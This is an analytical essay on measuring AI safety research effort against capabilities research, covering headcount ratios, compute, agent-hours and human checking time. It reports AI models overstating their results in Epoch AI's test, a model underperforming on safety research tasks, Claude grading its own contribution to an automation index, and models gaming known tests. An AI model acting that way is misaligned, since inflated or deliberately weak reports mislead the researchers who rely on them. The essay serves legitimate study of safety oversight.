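Suppose b is 10, so doubling total effort lowers the failure rate by about 7 percentage points, and rising capability adds 3 points a year. If total effort grows by 21% a year, it removes 1.9 points a year, and the failure rate still rises by 1.1 points a year. Effort would have to grow by 35% a year to keep the failure rate level. If b were 20, growth of 21% would be more than enough. These values are invented, but with estimates of b and c we could calculate how fast safety research has to grow, which we can't do from any ratio of researchers.

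To produce a series of inputs, the same organisation would have to count safety staff and compute in the same way every few months. McAleese's two surveys don't meet this standard, but the accounts that Dean and Larsen propose could, if they had a separate category for safety research.

A stable outcome measure needs tests that stay the same, or a change in the score might only reflect a change in the questions. The tests also have to stay secret, because a developer can train a model on tests it knows about and get a good score without making the model safer in other situations. Even then, a fixed test will become less useful as models learn to recognise it or nearly all of them pass. AISI might be able to maintain such a set of tests, since it doesn't sell a model and already tests frontier models before release.

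Lynch and colleagues ran each model 20 times, which they say is enough to show that a behaviour recurs but not to rank models. If a model passes all 20 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 16%. Reliably distinguishing a 3% failure rate from a 6% one takes about 750 runs of each model.

The test has to allow for a time delay, because research takes varying amounts of time to produce results. The improved training took about half a year to reach Anthropic's models, and Lindsey gives 6 to 18 months as the medium term for interpretability work. The team's older aim of fully understanding how a model works could take much longer. A test with a six-month delay would count quick fixes but make long-term research look useless.

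Even with good data, a simple correlation would mislead. Safety staff, compute and capability have all grown together, so any of them would appear to explain a trend in the results. There are also few independent cases, because there are only a handful of frontier labs and each new model inherits much of its training from the one before.

An experiment would avoid this problem. If a lab had 40 good requests for compute from its safety researchers but only enough chips for 20, it could choose among them by lottery. A year later, it could compare the two groups of projects. Funders could do the same with grant applications they find hard to rank. This would show what a little more compute or money achieves, but not what would happen if the whole field were ten times larger.

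*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) uses a convenient measure for such comparisons, the share of the gap between a model's starting score and a perfect score that each new training method closed. The test covered ten failures, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to design methods, a total of at most 224 hours, or less than six weeks of work for one person. The study compared people with AI systems, so it doesn't show what twice as many people would have achieved, but it does measure what a known amount of human effort produced. Repeating it with teams of different sizes would give an estimate of λ, which determines how much a ratio of 300 to 1 matters, at least for short projects with a clear score.

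## Counting AI systems that do research

A headcount of the researchers in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's study would include the 28 people but not the AI systems that worked on the same problems. Leaving out AI systems hardly mattered when they did little research, but they now do a lot of it at the frontier labs.

A headcount ratio can still be useful when some research is automated. If AI tools tripled every researcher's output, 300 capabilities researchers and 10 safety researchers would do the work of 900 and 30, which is still 30 to 1. The ratio becomes misleading when the tools help one side more, or when one side can afford more of them. A lab that gives its AI agents twice as much compute adds research capacity without hiring anyone.

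Estimates of how much AI adds to one person's work vary widely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and that Claude wrote most of it. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March, it asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, calculated that merging eight times as much code makes each researcher more than twice as productive, if the code is as good as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt thought a fourfold gain very unlikely if it meant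 that staff did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking.

### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic published its compute figures in September 2026 along with an index of how much of its AI R&D is done by AI systems. According to the index, Claude "leads" 26% of that work as of August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks, and Claude graded them.

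Sampling error is a minor problem. If the 15,000 tasks were spread evenly over seven months, a random sample of about 2,100 tasks would put the August figure within about two percentage points of the true share. The grading is harder to trust, because Claude was judging its own contribution. If it wrongly credited itself with leading 5% of the tasks that people had led, the true share would be 22%. The February figure is somewhat reassuring, because a grader with that bias would have reported at least 5% then. But the bias could have grown as people and agents began to share tasks in more complicated ways.

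The index also can't be converted into a number of researchers. If people still led as much work as before and Claude's 26% share was all additional work, the total would have grown by only 35%. But Claude also speeds up the work that people lead, which the index doesn't measure.

Nor can the growth continue at the same rate. A rise from 1% to 26% in six months is a doubling about every five and a half weeks, which would take the share past 100% before the end of the year. Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, has Claude leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and perhaps doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.)

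### METR's estimate of a doubled pace

An index of who leads the work doesn't show whether the work goes faster. METR studied that question at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. It had access to the company's data on unreleased models, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

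The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. The interval in the first row below comes from a news summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

| METR's analysis | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
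| Other reasonable ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from other developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case its own scores are the better guide.

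METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

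Despite the redactions, a doubling is credible, at least for tasks with clear answers. Some well-informed people had predicted less; according to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But METR measured capabilities, and nobody seems to have published a similar estimate for safety research. If capabilities research doubled its pace and safety research did not speed up, the gap would widen quickly even though the headcount ratio stayed the same.

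To double the pace of progress, AI would have to make researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result. Cotra works at METR but did not contribute to the study.

1. Models improve through larger training runs and through better algorithms. If only the algorithms improve faster, their progress has to speed up two- to threefold to double the overall pace.
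2. Better algorithms in turn need both researchers and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute grows no faster than before, the researchers' contribution has to rise by the square of that, or four- to ninefold.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more. Cotra's rough guess is a tenfold gain by now.

Anthropic's staff informally report that the company's internal models give them a gain of about twelvefold. Cotra stresses that this is like each researcher living through ten days for every day outside, and that a team of ten would achieve much less. Anthropic probably couldn't have matched the gain however many people it hired, and even a careful headcount would not measure it.

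### How much of the gain came from compute?

Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* disputes the 80%. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress = labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Labour here includes work by people and AI systems. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so a sensible lab also gives them more compute for experiments. If AI quadruples labour and compute stays the same, progress speeds up 2.1-fold. If the lab also quadruples its R&D compute, progress speeds up fourfold, and 45% of the gain (measured in logarithms) comes from the compute. Dividing METR's 80% the same way attributes 44 percentage points to AI and 36 to compute.

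METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, which goes into the models themselves, as the explanation. That doesn't rule out faster growth in R&D compute, which researchers use to run experiments on how to build the models.

Tadepalli's argument is weakest where it infers the extra compute from the lab's incentives. It relies on the next chip costing the lab no more than the last one, even though a lab short of chips has to take them from customers or training. If each doubling of R&D compute made further compute about two and a half times as expensive, the lab would add much less of it, and AI's share of the combined gain would return to about 80%. Tadepalli thinks such a steep rise is unlikely. The disagreement may also be partly about how to assign credit, because METR could reasonably credit AI with the results of compute that was worth adding only because of AI.

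The objection also changes the estimate of how many researchers an agent is worth. Cotra's fourfold to ninefold step assumes no extra compute. If labour and R&D compute rose together, a two- to threefold gain in labour would be enough to double the pace, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The same doubled pace could therefore result from AI making researchers three times or ten times as productive.

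In the example, a safety team that gets capable agents but no extra chips for experiments gains 2.1-fold, while a capabilities team that gets both gains fourfold. Cheap agents without more chips could therefore leave safety researchers further behind.

### Does automation help both sides equally?

Some people hope that AI agents will let a small safety field grow quickly, since anyone with money can rent them. The best evidence for this comes from an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, in which Claude agents worked on the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Anthropic reports that two human researchers closed 23% of this gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined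 work. The agents used about $18,000 of compute.

That comes to $22.50 per agent-hour. At this price, the $133 million that Tristan Harris recalled safety research organisations spending in 2025 would buy nearly six million agent-hours, or about 3,000 years of full-time work. That is roughly five times as much as McAleese's 600 technical researchers work in a year.

The experiment also gives reasons for caution, because its result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Few safety problems let researchers measure progress as a number between known lowest and highest scores. For example, researchers cannot score a method for detecting hidden aims by testing it on models whose aims are unknown.

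This is the main argument of those who expect capabilities research to gain more, as Aschenbrenner did in 2024. Much capabilities work consists of improving a metric, and agents have become extremely good at that. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up the code for training a small model without failing any correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

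But AI systems don't always do well on research tasks with a clear score. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) describes a test in which models had to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently devised. They could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which hadn't seen the human method, achieved 15% and 2% of its gain, respectively. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

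Some capabilities research is therefore also hard to automate. Speeding up existing code means trying many small changes, but inventing a training method apparently requires something that the models of mid-2026 mostly lacked. Safety and capabilities research both include easier and harder work. Debugging an interpretability tool is as easy to check as debugging a training run, and choosing what to study next is difficult in both fields.

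In Epoch AI's test, the models' write-ups also overstated their results. In capabilities research, rerunning the benchmark tends to expose a false claim of improvement, but a false claim that a model has no dangerous aims might go undetected until the model acts on them. Safety researchers therefore have to spend more of their own time checking what agents report. In November 2026, GPT-6 Astra was also found to underperform on safety research tasks (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #194*).

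The disputed 12% figure for Anthropic's compute suggests the opposite. If it is safety's share of AI-driven R&D, the company's safety researchers rely on agents more heavily than their colleagues do. That wouldn't prove that agents are as useful to them as to their colleagues, but it would suggest that agents are of some use to them.

Capabilities research probably gains more than safety research from today's agents, because more of its routine work can be checked automatically. The size of the difference is unknown.

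### Ten researchers against 300

In a hypothetical field with 10 safety researchers and 300 capabilities researchers, the ratio is 30 to 1. If the two groups divide 1,000 AI agents in proportion to their compute, using Anthropic's figure of 6% for safety, safety gets 60 agents and capabilities gets 940. If each agent does as much as one researcher, the groups have the equivalent of 70 and 1,240 researchers, and the effective ratio falls to about 18 to 1.

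Now let a capabilities agent still be worth one researcher while the value of a safety agent varies:

| Worth of one safety agent | Effective ratio with 1,000 agents | Effective ratio with 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 researchers | 9.5 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| 1 researcher | 18 to 1 | 16 to 1 |
| half a researcher | 31 to 1 | 31 to 1 |
| a quarter of a researcher | 50 to 1 | 61 to 1 |
| a tenth of a researcher | 78 to 1 | 139 to 1 |

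The headcount ratio is 30 to 1 in every row. Agents narrow the gap only if a safety agent is worth more than about 52% of a capabilities agent. That threshold is the compute ratio (15.7 to 1) divided by the headcount ratio, so it doesn't depend on the number of agents. Adding more agents moves the combined ratio further from 30 to 1, and with 10,000 of them the ten safety researchers hardly affect it.

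The example leaves out the compute that experiments need, and it assumes that nobody has to check the agents' work. The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Suppose each researcher can check the work of four agents, and unchecked work counts for nothing. With 10,000 agents, the ten safety researchers can use 40 of them and the 300 capabilities researchers can use 1,200. If each agent does as much as one researcher, the effective ratio is 1,500 to 50, or 30 to 1, the same as the headcount ratio. The headcount ratio is therefore informative when the time people have for checking limits both sides.

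But if capabilities researchers can leave the checking to automatic tests, they can use all 9,400 of their agents while safety researchers still use 40. The ratio then rises to 194 to 1. Better automatic checks could therefore help safety research more than additional agents would.

### What to count instead

Three quantities would together do most of what people once wanted from a headcount.

*Compute by purpose* would record how many chip-hours went to safety research and how many to capabilities research. It would list experiments separately from running agents because, if Tadepalli is right, a team with many agents and few experiments gets only part of the benefit. Job logs like those Dean and Larsen propose could supply the numbers.

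*Agent-hours* would show how much of that compute was used for researchers' work. The count has to be separate for each model, since an hour of Mythos Preview was worth far more than an hour of Claude Opus 4 on the speedup test. It should also be separate for each kind of task, because the same model can be excellent at optimising code and poor at inventing methods. Adding up agent-hours across models and tasks would repeat the mistake of counting a doctoral student in robotics and a frontier engineer as two capabilities researchers.

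The third quantity is the *human time available to check results*. If the ten safety researchers in the example could each spend 20 hours a week on checking, and their 60 agents ran day and night, they would have one hour of checking time for every 50 hours of agent work. On the same assumptions, the capabilities side, with 300 people and 940 agents, would have one hour for every 26. A headcount doesn't distinguish researchers who only supervise agents from those who rarely look at the agents' output, so a lab would have to ask its staff how they spend their time.

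Automated reviewers can make that time go further but can't yet replace it. When Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website, it found that an automated review of every code change would have caught about a third of them. The rest would have needed a person or another kind of test. These bugs were also in ordinary software, where it is at least clear afterwards that something broke.
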